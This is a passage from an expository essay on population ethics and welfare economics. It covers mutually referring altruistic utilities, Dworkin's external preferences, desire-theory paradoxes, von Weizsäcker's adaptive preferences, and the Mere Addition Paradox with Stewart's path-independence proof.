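These problems come from feelings that reinforce each other. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) requires only that the product of the two weights, ab, be less than 1, which allows strong feelings if the weights have opposite signs. If Romeo puts a weight of 2 on Juliet and she puts −2 on him, their full scores are 3.6 and −3.2, and extra spaghetti for Romeo pleases him and annoys her, as one would expect. However, they would not reach these scores by repeatedly reacting to each other, because that requires ab to lie between −1 and 1, and here it is −4. This matters if the scores are supposed to describe how the two would end up feeling, but less if an observer only wants a consistent ranking.

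With two minds and weights of 0.5, V₁ = (4/3)(u₁ + 0.5u₂). The loop contributes only the factor of 4/3, which doesn't affect rankings, so Romeo ranks outcomes exactly as he would if he put a weight of 0.5 on Juliet's private score and ignored her feelings about him.

### Many minds

Now let each of n minds put the same weight a on every other mind's full score. Each full score appears in the equations of the n − 1 other minds, so adding up all the equations gives

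T = U + a(n − 1)T

T = U / (1 − a(n − 1))

where U is the total of the private scores and T is the total of the full scores. The denominator reaches zero when n = 1 + 1/a, which is 101 minds if a is 0.01.

World P has 100 forest-lovers, each with a private score of 10. If each puts a weight of 0.01 on every other, their full scores depend on how many of them there are:

| Number of forest-lovers | Full score of each |
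|---|---|
| 2 | about 10.1 |
| 51 | 20 |
| 91 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 |
| 101 | no solution |
| 102 | −1,000 |
| 201 | −10 |

One birth in P is therefore enough to leave everyone without a score, even though the forest-lovers' attitudes to one another have not changed and a weight of 0.01 is small.

The growing population also changes what each mind prefers well before the breakdown. Solving for a single mind shows that it ranks outcomes as if it gave every other mind's private score a weight of a / (1 − a(n − 2)). This weight is 0.01 for two minds, 0.02 for 52 and 0.5 for 100. Suppose a forest-lover could give up 1 unit of its own private score so that another mind gained 3. In a population of 52 it would refuse, because the gain is worth 0.06 to it, but in a population of 100 it would agree, because the gain is worth 1.5. The other 98 minds' private scores stay the same, yet their presence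 reverses the choice, so the forest-lover's ranking is not separable. At 101 minds, where the full scores cease to exist, the formula would give a weight of 1, so each mind would care about every other as much as about itself.

An observer who adds up the full scores doesn't get an additive ranking either. Suppose 99 forest-lovers have full scores totaling 49,500, and a mind with a private score of −10 joins them. The total rises to 98,000, because the newcomer cares about the others and they care about it. The newcomer's full score is about 960, almost all of it from caring about the others.

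Concern also extends through intermediaries. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, one person cares about a friend, and the friend and a third person care about each other. In the solution to the equations, the first person's score depends on how the third is doing, even if the first has never heard of the third.

### Bergstrom's condition and two repairs

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when a system like this gives each person a unique utility function over allocations of goods. He shows that well-behaved systems can be studied with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. In the form that Heifetz and colleagues state, the condition is that one can choose a positive scale factor hᵢ for each mind so that, for every mind i,

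hᵢ > Σ hⱼ|aᵢⱼ|

where aᵢⱼ is the weight mind i puts on mind j and the sum runs over all the other minds. If every scale factor is 1, this simply means that each mind's weights on the others add up to less than 1, ignoring their signs. When all the weights equal a, no choice of scale factors improves on this, and the condition becomes a(n − 1) < 1.

The scale factors help when concern is lopsided. For example, weights of 4 in one direction and 0.1 in the other satisfy the inequality with scale factors of 5 and 1. Heifetz and colleagues say the two-person case requires both weights to be below 1, which is stricter than their own inequality. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary, since Romeo's weight of 2 and Juliet's weight of −2 fail it but still give sensible scores.

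*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) uses a weaker test, which requires a certain determinant not to be zero. For two minds with fixed weights, the determinant is 1 − ab. Passing this test guarantees that no other solution is nearby, but it doesn't rule out the absurd solution of −6 and −8, for which the determinant is −3. The paper relies on the usual ways of choosing weights to exclude such cases.

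Bergstrom extends the theory to a countably infinite number of people, which covers an endless series of generations. If each generation has a private score of 10 and puts a weight of 0.5 on the next generation's full score, each has a full score of 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which is 20. This solution is unique only if the scores are required to stay within bounds, because a series in which generation t has a full score of 20 + 2ᵗ also satisfies every equation.

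A growing population can stay within Bergstrom's condition if the weights on other minds' scores shrink as it grows. Simon and colleagues make each person's weights on their own private score and on the other person's full score add up to 1, which prevents runaway scores as long as everyone gives some weight to themselves. With n minds, each could divide a fixed amount of concern k, less than 1, equally among the other n − 1. For any population of two or more, the full scores then add up to U / (1 − k), where U is the total of the private scores. If k is 0.5, for example, the total is 2U. An observer who adds up the full scores therefore gets an additive ranking again.

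Individual minds' rankings still shift, though. Two minds with private scores of 10 each have a full score of 20 when k is 0.5. If a third mind arrives with a private score of 4, the total rises from 40 to 48, but the first two minds' full scores fall to 17.6 each. They consider the arrival a change for the worse, even though the newcomer has taken nothing from them, because each now divides its concern between the other and someone less happy. Average utilitarianism has a similar problem. This is also a strange description of love, since parents do not usually care less about their first child because strangers have had children. A more natural version would give each mind a limited circle, such as 50 friends at 0.01 each. The population could then grow indefinitely without breaking the condition.

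The other repair removes the loop. Ray and Vohra describe the economist Paul Samuelson's approach, in which a person's final utility depends on other people's private utilities. With weights of 2, Romeo would have 10 + 2 × 4 = 18 and Juliet would have 4 + 2 × 10 = 24, and neither a large weight nor a large population could make the utilities inconsistent. Simon and colleagues think this misses part of what altruists care about, because Juliet's wellbeing includes whatever she gets from caring about others. Samuelson's answer was that if the back-and-forth converges, every final utility is a function of the private utilities anyway. That seems right, although the weights on the private utilities may depend on who else exists, as they do among the forest-lovers.

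### Counting well-loved people more than once

Suppose that Ben and Cal each put a weight of 0.5 on Ann's full score, and there are no other feelings among the three. The total of their full scores is

2u(Ann) + u(Ben) + u(Cal)

so Ann's private score counts twice. An observer who can give 10 units to Ann or 15 to Ben will give them to Ann. With 100 such admirers, Ann would count 51 times as much as any of them. If Ben and Cal hated her instead, with weights of −0.5, she would count for nothing, and if a third person joined them, the total would rise whenever she suffered. Heifetz and colleagues give the general result: a planner who maximizes a sum of full scores is maximizing a sum of private scores, with weights set by the network of affection.

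In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that utilitarians should count only personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and leave out external preferences, which are about what other people get. If a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, some people who never swim may favour the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their preferences gives each swimmer the benefit of someone else's vote as well as their own. Dworkin thought this broke utilitarianism's promise to count everybody equally.

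Harsanyi originally proposed excluding only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, so it can't oblige anyone to help satisfy another person's ill will. He later favoured excluding all external preferences, because otherwise someone with many well-wishers would count for more than someone with few.

One reply is that no one has been counted twice. If Ben and Cal really are better off when Ann does well, then giving her 10 units benefits her by 10 and each of them by 5, and a total of 20 is correct. The complaint is stronger if Ben merely wants Ann to do well and never hears what happened to her, because it is then hard to see what he has gained.

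Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* offers a way to tell these cases apart. The "scope problem" is that people desire many things that seem to have nothing to do with their own welfare. Barrett suggests that a desire has both an object, which is the thing desired, and a target, which is the person for whose sake it is desired. A parent may want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. If only desires for one's own sake bear on one's welfare, then Ben's purely unselfish wish for Ann's success doesn't count toward his welfare, and no special rule against external preferences is needed to exclude it. However, a man's desire that Ann suffer for his own enjoyment would still count, so Harsanyi's exclusion of malice would need a separate defense.

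David Bell and Ralph Keeney raised a related objection about a single person's values. If Romeo's score includes Juliet's full score, it includes her pleasure at his pleasure, and so on without end. They concluded that altruists should consider only each other's private scores. Simon and colleagues reply that solving the equations together avoids the endless series. This works, but it doesn't answer Dworkin's objection, because the solved scores still give Ann extra weight in the sum.

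Excluding external preferences is also a problem for an observer who wants to respect what minds value. A parent may want most of all for her child to flourish, and the observer would have to ignore that. The problem is worse for the fixed-date rule, whose defenders said later minds would be safe because many people alive today care about them. That concern is an external preference, so an agent that followed the fixed-date rule and excluded external preferences would give later minds no weight.

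### Wanting to be badly off

A loop can also arise within one mind if welfare is getting what one wants, as on the desire theory that Heathwood describes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014). Fred Feldman noticed that this theory has trouble with someone who wants to be badly off, and Ben Bradley took up the problem in *A Paradox for Some Theories of Welfare* (2007).

In Skow's example, a man's ordinary desires, for beer, peanuts and warm weather, are mostly frustrated at some moment and contribute −6 to his welfare. He also desires, with intensity 10, that his welfare be negative. If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, which is positive, so the desire is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, which is negative, so the desire is satisfied.

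A defender of the desire theory could deny that anybody can have this combination of desires. Skow considers someone who is eating peanuts, wants them with intensity 20, and wants to be badly off with intensity 10. His welfare is 10, so the second desire is frustrated and there is no contradiction. But his desire for peanuts fades as he eats, and the contradiction appears once it drops below 10. If the combination is impossible, he would have to stop wanting to be badly off at that instant, even though nothing seems to him to have changed except his appetite. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in the sense of being disposed to pursue it from wanting it in a more robust sense. Perhaps some self-destructive people want to be badly off only in the first sense, but it is hard to believe that this is true of all of them.

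The denial would also have to cover pairs of people. Suppose that A's only desire is for B to be well off, and B's only desire is for A to be badly off. If A is well off, B's desire is frustrated, so B is badly off. But then A's desire is frustrated too, so A is badly off. Assuming instead that A is badly off leads to the conclusion that A is well off. Each desire is ordinary, and neither person needs to know about the other's. Romeo and Juliet had the same pattern of feelings when he loved her and she hated him, but their equations had a solution because their scores could take any value, while A's and B's desires are either satisfied or not.

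Skow's solution is to let satisfaction come in degrees. The simplest case is someone whose only desire is that none of their desires be satisfied. Let s be the degree to which this desire is satisfied, from 0 to 1. What it asks for is its own failure, which happens to degree 1 − s. If s can only be 0 or 1, then s = 1 − s has no solution. If s can take any value in between, the solution is one half. (Skow's own scale runs from −1 to 1, so his answer is the midpoint, 0.)

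In the case of the man with the frustrated ordinary desires, suppose that welfare at any moment must lie between −20 and 20, and that his wish to be badly off goes from fully satisfied at −20 to fully frustrated at 20 along a straight line. His welfare W then satisfies

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/20)

which gives W = −4. His wish is satisfied to degree 0.2, which adds 2 to his welfare and leaves it negative. The straight line isn't essential. As long as satisfaction falls continuously as welfare rises, there is a level at which the two sides agree.

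This answers the charge that the desire theory contradicts itself, but it doesn't determine how well off the man is. If his wish were already fully satisfied at −10 and fully frustrated at 10, his welfare would be −3 instead of −4. The one half also depends on how degrees are assigned. If the desire's failure happened to degree 1 − s² instead, s would be about 0.62. Skow admits that he has no general theory of what fixes these degrees. He suspects that a runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes 3:01 has her desire satisfied to some positive degree, but he doesn't say what degree.

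Skow also has to deny that anyone can have a sharp cut-off desire, one that is fully satisfied if welfare is even slightly negative and not satisfied at all otherwise, because such a desire would bring the contradiction back. He doubts that people can tell by reflection whether their desires are like this. For those who insist that a desire is either satisfied or not, he suggests letting welfare depend on how close each desire is to being satisfied, which works the same way. Either version seems more believable than denying that the man in the bar wants what he says he wants.

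### No answer and too many answers

A system of values that refer to one another can have no solution, several solutions, or a single solution that makes no sense:

| Case | Consistent answers |
|---|---|
| Mutual weights of 1, private scores 10 and 4 | None |
| Yes-or-no desire to be badly off, other desires contributing −6 | None |
| Mutual weights of 1, private scores 10 and −10 | Infinitely many |
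| Each person's full score is the square root of the other's | Two: both 0 or both 1 |
| Yes-or-no desire to be well off, and no other desires | Two: well off or badly off |
| Mutual weights of 2, private scores 10 and 4 | One: −6 and −8 |

Only the cases with no solution are true inconsistencies. An observer can't resolve them with a rule for choosing between solutions, because there are none. Something in the values has to change, such as the size of the weights or the assumption that satisfaction is yes-or-no.

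In cases with several answers, the equations are consistent but don't determine which answer is right. With private scores of 10 and −10 and weights of 1, they imply only that one full score is 10 higher than the other. Similarly, if someone's sole desire is to be well off, we can consistently suppose either that he is well off, because his desire is satisfied, or that he is badly off, because it isn't. Skow thinks there may be no fact about how well such a person's life is going, but notes that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, would need a definite number. One could always take the highest solution, but nothing in the person's desires supports that rule.

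The case with −6 and −8 has exactly one answer, so neither description fits. We should reject it because it conflicts with what we mean by benevolence.

The square-root case, which Ray and Vohra take from Vásquez and Weretka, represents two people in love who could both be happy or both be unhappy. If each starts at 0, neither cheers the other up, and both stay at 0. If each starts at 0.01, their reactions to each other raise both to 0.1, then to about 0.32, and eventually toward 1. The same two minds in the same circumstances can therefore have a total of 0 or close to 2, depending on how they felt at the start.

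## When a ranking that shifts with the status quo can have one score

If a score V gives each world a number, the changes in score around any closed loop of worlds sum to zero. For example, moving from P to Q changes the score by V(Q) − V(P), and moving back changes it by V(P) − V(Q). Conversely, if an observer's gains and losses sum to zero around every loop, we can build a score by giving one world a 0 and every other world the total gain along any route from that first world, since every route to the same world gives the same total.

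An observer who follows the existing-minds rule fails this test. Moving from P to Q loses 800 points by the forest-lovers' scores, and moving back loses 1,100 by the city-lovers' scores, so the loop sums to −1,900.

So no score on worlds reproduces the strength of these preferences, or even their order. But it is hard to see what harm this does. The observer approves of neither move, so it stays wherever it starts. Nobody can lead it in circles, because that would require a loop in which it approved of every move.

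### Money pumps

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) describes such a loop in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*. A man willingly sells his piano for €500. Once it is gone, he values a similar piano at more than €700, so he buys one for €700. He wanted each trade when he made it, but he now has a piano again and is €200 poorer. If somebody then gives him €200, he will welcome that too, and he will be back where he began.

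Without the gift, a trader could repeat the cycle until the man ran out of money. This is called a money pump, and it is the standard argument that circular preferences are irrational. The man might object that he made no mistake, because he got what he wanted every time. The usual reply is that he could have kept his piano and his €200, and he prefers more money to less whatever he currently thinks of pianos.

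The observer of P and Q, by contrast, would demand compensation for leaving P and again for leaving Q, so a trader who moved it from P to Q and back would lose money. People behave like this in experiments on the endowment effect, in which those who happen to own a coffee mug value it more than those who don't.

### Preferences that adapt to what one has

Von Weizsäcker asks whether economists can still speak of progress when people's circumstances shape their wants. He compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. Such a rod might still be useful if we knew how its length changed.

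In his theory, people choose between baskets, which are lists of quantities of goods. Someone who keeps consuming basket x eventually settles into certain preferences, called the preferences induced by x and written ρ(x). In his "class room model" this takes one period, so yesterday's basket induces today's preferences. In his continuous model, preferences drift towards ρ(x) as long as the person keeps consuming x.

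Preferences are adaptive if the following holds for any two baskets x and y:

If a person with preferences ρ(x) prefers y to x, then a person with preferences ρ(y) also prefers y to x.

The same must hold with "likes y at least as much as x" in place of "prefers y to x". For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences are a special case. The definition also allows Berliners to prefer Berlin while Parisians prefer Paris, as in P and Q. It rules out the piano owner, who prefers €500 to his piano but no longer does once he has the €500.

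Von Weizsäcker thinks that human preferences in general are adaptive. For example, the Prussian kings struggled to get their subjects to eat potatoes, but the subjects later preferred potatoes to other staples. Over longer periods, people tend to want the mix of foods they are used to, even if they want fish after several days of meat. He also argues from evolution that people with the piano owner's preferences would have been easy for others to exploit and so less likely to survive.

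In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Christoph Vanberg agrees that adaptive preferences capture something important about human psychology. He is less persuaded by the argument that behaviour would be unpredictable if preferences were "anti-adaptive", like the piano owner's. Even if this argument is right, some third theory might explain why behaviour is fairly predictable.

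### When approved steps can't form a circle

An improvement sequence is a series of changes each of which the person prefers, at the time, to staying put. It is circular if it ends where it began. One might expect adaptive preferences to prevent this, since nobody who has them regrets the latest step. But von Weizsäcker gives a case with three options in which they don't:

| What the person is used to | Ranking, best first |
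|---|---|
| x | y, x, z |
| y | z, y, x |
| z | x, z, y |

The person wants to move from x to y, from y to z, and from z back to x. After each move, the new ranking still puts the new option above the one just left, so the preferences meet the definition. The definition doesn't rule out this three-option cycle because it applies to only two options at a time.

To exclude such cases, von Weizsäcker makes three assumptions about preferences over baskets. Continuity requires that if someone prefers y to x, they still do after a small enough change in y, x or their tastes. Non-satiation requires that more of every good is always better. An indifference curve joins baskets that a person likes equally. When there are two goods, regularity requires that two indifference curves through the same basket, drawn for different tastes, either coincide or meet nowhere else. Von Weizsäcker calls regularity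 "single crossing" in his later open-access book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024).

With more than two goods, he also needs a kind of triangle inequality. If x, y and z form an improvement sequence, then some mixture of x and z could replace y as the middle step. The idea is that people who resist change shouldn't need a detour through something unlike both the start and the end.

His Theorem 1 states that under these assumptions, if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence of any length is circular. The full proof is long, but he gives a short argument for a special case. Let U(x; q) be how happy someone with tastes q is with basket x, and suppose that these numbers can be compared across tastes. Suppose also that people are happiest with a basket once they are used to it, so that U(x; ρ(x)) is at least U(x; q) for every q. Each move that someone approves of then raises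 their happiness, and getting used to the new basket doesn't lower it, so they can't get back to where they started.

### A score for where improvement can lead

Theorem 2 goes in the other direction. It assumes that no improvement sequence is circular and that a person with a constant budget and constant prices eventually settles on the same basket whatever their initial tastes. Von Weizsäcker shows that there is then a function V, which he calls a quasi-utility function, such that

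V(y) > V(x) if and only if some improvement sequence leads from x to y.

The function depends only on the basket, not on anyone's current tastes. The proof uses the baskets people settle on in the long run. Whenever someone settles on y although they could have afforded x, an improvement sequence leads from x to y. If these long-run choices formed a circle, the improvement sequences would form one too, which the theorem assumes can't happen. A standard result in economics then gives a utility function for choices without such circles.

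It also follows that the preferences are adaptive. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, summarizes the theory as the claim that improvement sequences are acyclic if and only if preferences are adaptive. But the case of x, y and z shows that adaptive preferences don't guarantee acyclic sequences without the extra assumptions.

Von Weizsäcker's example with two goods makes V concrete. Call the goods coffee and tea, and let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts someone consumes. Let w be the ratio of coffee to tea they are used to and p the price of coffee divided by the price of tea. Leaving out a constant, the ratio they choose today is

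z = w^μ × p^(−1/γ)

where μ is the strength of habit, from 0 up to but not including 1, and 1/γ is how readily they replace one drink with the other while their tastes stay the same. If μ = 1/2 and γ = 2, this becomes z = √(w/p).

Suppose they are used to drinking equal amounts of coffee and tea, and the relative price of coffee, p, falls from 1 to 1/4. At first they drink twice as much coffee as tea. In the classroom model, the ratio then rises to 2.83, then 3.36, and eventually 4, because each increase makes them like coffee more. In the long run the ratio they choose, z, equals the ratio they are used to, w, so z = 1/p. Someone whose tastes never changed would make the same long-run choices if they maximized V = √(x₁x₂).

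At any moment, though, they prefer baskets with a smaller value of w/x₁ + 1/x₂. Every row of the table except the last gives this value for three baskets, written as amounts of coffee and tea, so lower is better. The last row gives V, where higher is better.

| | 32 and 8 | 25 and 12 | 19 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to 32 and 8 | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.263 |
| Used to 25 and 12 | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.162 |
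| Used to 19 and 19 | 0.156 | 0.123 | 0.105 |
| V | 16 | 17.3 | 19 |

Much as with P and Q, a person used to either the first or the last basket prefers that one to the other. But the coffee-drinker would accept the middle basket and, once used to it, would accept the last. Two improvements can therefore lead from the first basket to the last, even though the coffee-drinker would refuse a direct swap.

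There is no such route back, because every approved step raises V. For any basket, w/x₁ + 1/x₂ is at least 2√w/V, since the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. For the basket a person is used to, the sum is exactly 2√w/V. A basket they prefer must have a lower sum, which is possible only if its V is higher.

V also avoids the problem in Broome's example of comfort and excitement, where equally good formulas gave different rankings. The same problem arises here if we score each basket by the tastes of someone used to it. With the formula above, that person gives the basket 2/x₂, which makes 19 and 19 the best of the three. Dividing the formula by w changes nobody's preferences, but the score becomes 2/x₁, which makes 32 and 8 the best. V is the same under both formulas because it depends only on which baskets people prefer.

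### Is a higher V better?

V tells us where a person could go by steps they would approve of at the time. It doesn't follow that a basket with a higher V is better for them. Von Weizsäcker connects the two with his Improvement Axiom: given a choice between an improvement sequence and staying put, people prefer the sequence, even though they know that their tastes will change along the way. (He adds the condition that they don't expect to go round in circles.)

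Vanberg points out that this axiom introduces a new kind of preference, because people compare whole sequences of baskets rather than single baskets, as they do in the rest of the theory. Someone might well prefer a sequence of small improvements to no change without agreeing that the last basket is better than the first. Inferring a preference for the last basket from a preference for the sequence therefore requires a further principle.

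He also doubts that the axiom holds for harmful habits. Learning to enjoy the piano is a good example for von Weizsäcker, but drinking and smoking can develop in the same way. A person who sees that a series of cigarettes, each welcome at the time, will end in addiction may reasonably prefer never to start.

Vanberg also worries about coercion. If a higher V means that an option is truly better for someone, an economist could recommend forcing them to move straight to it, as a parent might force a child to practise the piano. This fits badly with von Weizsäcker's aim of a welfare economics that respects free choice. Vanberg contrasts "utility individualism", which judges policies by people's true interests, with "choice individualism", which lets people choose. If von Weizsäcker favours choice individualism, he doesn't need a single correct ranking, and it doesn't matter whether preferences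 are adaptive.

This objection seems right about what V can justify. In the coffee example, V gives an adviser a reason to offer the middle basket, but not to impose the last one. The coffee-drinker hasn't agreed to anything that would make the last basket better by their current preferences.

Sometimes people won't take the route even when it exists. Von Weizsäcker notes that if a person's long-run choices depend on where they start, they may settle on a basket that is better than everything nearby but has a lower V than one further away. To reach the basket with the higher V, they might first have to spend more than their budget. He suspects health care systems are like this. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system, and he guesses that the three systems have different values of V, but he thinks none of the countries would vote to switch.

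### From baskets to populations

His theorems are about baskets of goods, so extending them to populations of minds goes beyond what he proved. The extension looks natural at first, because we can put a population in place of a basket and let ρ(X) be the preferences of the minds in X. The observer's ranking then depends on the present population, much as a person's ranking depends on what they are used to. As far as P and Q are concerned, the observer's preferences are adaptive.

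But minds come in whole numbers. An earlier paper, von Weizsäcker's *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), describes continuity as essential to the proof and warns that the theorem does not simply carry over to goods that come in whole units. Non-satiation is also hard to apply to populations. Someone who likes coffee and tea is better off with more of both, but forest-lovers needn't welcome more forest-lovers and more city-lovers.

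Without these assumptions, preferences can again form a circle through x, y and z. Suppose that 100 minds can live in the hills, in a marsh or on the coast, and that their tastes change when they move. Hill-dwellers give the hills 10, the marsh 12 and the coast 1. Marsh-dwellers give the marsh 10, the coast 12 and the hills 1. Coast-dwellers give the coast 10, the hills 12 and the marsh 1. If an observer adds up the minds' current scores before each move, then going from the hills to the marsh, to the coast and back to the hills gains 200 points at each step, or 600 around the circle.

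These minds expect a 12 from each move but get only a 10, which von Weizsäcker's short argument for Theorem 1 rules out. They still don't regret moving, because by then they rate the place they left at 1. Adaptive preferences alone therefore don't seem to guarantee that populations will avoid going in circles.

The minds may not even have adaptive preferences. Suppose again that each mind's score depends only on whether the land holds forests or cities. With 100 forest-lovers and 73 city-lovers alive, forests score 1,073 in total and cities 1,076. The observer approves of a plan to replace the forests with cities and create one more forest-lover. After that, forests score 1,083 and cities 1,078, so the observer approves of replanting the forests. When one of the forest-lovers dies of old age, everything is back as it started, but the observer has paid for felling and replanting.

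This is the piano owner's mistake. A person who moves to Paris gets used to it through habit, but a population gets used to a change only if the minds that arrive with it favour the change, and here the newcomer doesn't. An observer that looked ahead might refuse the plan because of what a later population would do, but it would then be denying existing minds a change they want.

If there are finitely many possible worlds and no improvement sequence is circular, a consistent score exists. We can list the worlds so that every approved move goes forward in the list, then number them in order. This is weaker than Theorem 2's result, because a higher score no longer guarantees a route. For example, suppose that the observer in P would approve of moving to a third world, R, and that it would approve of no other move between P, Q and R. R must then score above P. No route links Q to either of them,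 so if a higher score always meant that there was a route, Q would have to tie with both, which is impossible because P and R have different scores.

Neither this numbering nor the theorems make the score additive, so an additive score over minds needs a separate argument. In the coffee example, the logarithm of V is the sum of a coffee term and a tea term, but those are goods in one person's basket, and the theorem would allow other forms.

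Such an argument works in one special case, where no population gives a world a higher total than that world's own residents do. This is the assumption behind von Weizsäcker's short argument, applied to populations. If the observer approves of a move from X to Y, the residents of X give Y a higher total than they give X. The residents of Y give Y at least as high a total as the residents of X do. Y therefore scores higher than X under the residents' rule, which is additive.

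P and Q meet this condition, since each gets a higher total from its own residents than from the other world's. But this depends on the two populations being about the same size. A thousand forest-lovers would give Q a total of 2,000, well above the 1,200 from its own residents, just because there are more of them.

### Influence between people

Most of von Weizsäcker's theory concerns one person whose own past shapes their tastes. The 2005 paper sketches an extension in which other people's consumption also shapes those tastes. It treats a society as one "super-person" and gives it a score that is not a sum. Roughly, one picks a reference distribution of goods and finds, for each person, the factor by which it would have to be scaled to make them as well off as they are now. If the factors are 1.2 for one person and 1.5 for another, the current distribution scores 1.2, the lower of the two.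 The society's score is the highest that any way of sharing out its goods could achieve.

On this approach, a path counts as an improvement only if everyone's factor rises. As von Weizsäcker notes, the Improvement Axiom then includes a "no envy assumption", because people have to welcome their own small gains even when their neighbours gain much more. The number of people is also fixed, so the extension doesn't cover the creation of minds.

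In the 2013 paper, von Weizsäcker argues that imitation works much like habit. If people like a good more after seeing their neighbours buy it, a fall in its price will again have a larger effect in the long run than at first. He expects similar theorems to hold but thinks the welfare economics is harder, partly because the ways people influence one another change, for example with information technology. He devotes a whole part of the 2024 book to imitation, which he treats as a case of adaptive preferences.

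In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, von Weizsäcker (2017) also argues that preferences influenced by other people should count only if those influences face competition. Competition may not be enough, since someone exposed to rival influences can still fall back on the default option. But an agent that creates minds and chooses their tastes faces no competition, so by this standard it couldn't justify building cities by citing the approval of city-lovers it had created.

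## Whether the order of comparison matters

In the circular cases above, either a person's tastes or the minds the observer consulted changed along the way. But someone whose standards never change can also accept every step towards a population they would reject. The best-known example is Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox.

### From ten excellent lives to thousands of barely good ones

Suppose that population A consists of 10 people with a welfare of 100 each. A+ contains the same people plus another 10 with a welfare of 10, whose lives are worth living and who make no difference to the original group. B contains 20 people with a welfare of 60 each. Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, describes three beliefs that most people would hold about populations like these:

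- A+ is not worse than A, since it differs only in having extra people whose lives are worth living.
- B is better than A+, since it has more welfare in total and on average, and nobody is worse off than anybody else.
- B is worse than A, since everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A.

These claims can't all be true. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+ after all.

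Parfit thought the belief about A and B was the easiest of the three to deny. A life with a welfare of 60 may still be good, so perhaps B is better than A. But we can repeat the same two steps from B. Suppose in each round the population doubles, the newcomers have a tenth of the existing people's welfare, and everyone then moves to three-fifths of what the existing people had.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Score with a critical level of 20 |
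|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 1,440 | 640 |
| 4 | 160 | 13 | 2,074 | −1,126 |
| 9 | 5,120 | 1 | 5,160 | −97,240 |

After nine rounds there are 5,120 people whose lives are barely worth living. Anyone who thinks each round is an improvement must think this population is better than the original ten people with excellent lives, which is an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion.

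Total utilitarianism accepts every step, since the total rises from 1,000 in A to 1,100 in A+ and 1,200 in B. A critical level of 20 rejects the addition, which lowers the score from 800 to 700, and approves of the equalising step, which brings it back to 800. B therefore ties with A, and later rounds are worse. (A critical level only moves the problem, though. On this view 801 people with a welfare of 21 are better than A.)

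### Choices that depend on what else is available

David Boonin-Vail proposed avoiding the contradiction by comparing choices instead of outcomes. Choosing A+ might be no worse than choosing A when those are the only options, but worse when B is also available.

Parfit agreed that this is coherent. Suppose you could save a stranger's arm by making a great sacrifice. This would be admirable but not required. If the same sacrifice could save both of the stranger's arms, saving only one would be wrong, although saving neither would still be permissible. So whether saving one arm is a worse choice than saving neither depends on whether you could have saved both.

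Parfit denied that this solves his paradox. It shows that someone can consistently consider B a worse choice than A, but it gives them no reason to. If B is the better outcome and no moral constraint forbids producing it, it is hard to see why choosing it would be worse. Boonin-Vail appealed to the idea that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Parfit replied that this idea fails when our choices affect who will exist. Using up resources might greatly lower the quality of life in the distant future without being worse for anyone, because different people would have lived if we had conserved them, yet we still seem to have a reason not to use them up.

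*Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* argues that the paradoxes return even if we shift from outcomes to choices to avoid assuming that "better than" is transitive. Transitivity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

### Stewart's theorem

Stewart's *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics* gives a version of the paradox that doesn't use a ranking. It starts with a choice function C, which takes a menu S (a finite set of available populations) and returns C(S), the set of permissible ones. At least one population in each menu must be permissible, but choices from large menus need not follow from comparisons between pairs.

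His only general constraint is Path Independence:

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

An agent can split its options into two groups, discard the impermissible ones from each, and choose from what remains. The result must be the same as if it had considered all the options at once. Stewart's reason is that the order in which someone considers the options has no ethical significance. If the order affected the choice, whoever set the agenda could manipulate it.

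The ethical premises concern only choices between two populations:

- **Mere Addition:** If everyone has positive welfare, it is permissible to choose the population with the extra people.
- **Non-Anti-Egalitarianism:** If two populations have the same size, and one has equal welfare levels and a higher total, choosing the unequal one is impermissible.

Stewart proves that these premises and Path Independence imply a weak form of the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of blissful lives, there is a population of drab lives that it would be permissible to choose instead.

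To see why, let A be the same 10 people at 100, but let A+ now add 9,990 people at 1. Let E be a population of 10,000 people who all have 1.1. E's total is 11,000, slightly more than A+'s total of 10,990. Mere Addition makes A+ permissible in a choice between A and A+, and Non-Anti-Egalitarianism makes E the only permissible choice between A+ and E. Now suppose that someone tries to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by insisting that only A is permissible in a choice between A and E. The result then depends on the order:

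- If they compare A+ with E first, E remains, and then only A survives the comparison with E.
- If they compare A with E first, A remains, and then A and A+ are both permissible.

Whether A+ is permissible depends on the order of comparison, so this person violates Path Independence. The only way to satisfy it is to allow E in a choice between A and E.

Path Independence is equivalent to two simpler conditions taken together. Property α requires that a permissible option remain permissible when other options are removed. Aizerman's Axiom requires that an impermissible option not become permissible when only other impermissible options are removed.

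Stewart's main proof uses these conditions to work out which options are permissible when A, A+ and E are all available. A+ can't be permissible, because Property α would then make it permissible when only A+ and E are available, and it isn't. A can't be the only permissible option either. If it were, A+ and E would both be impermissible, and removing E would make A+ permissible, which Aizerman's Axiom forbids. So E must be permissible, and by Property α it is still permissible when only A and E are available.

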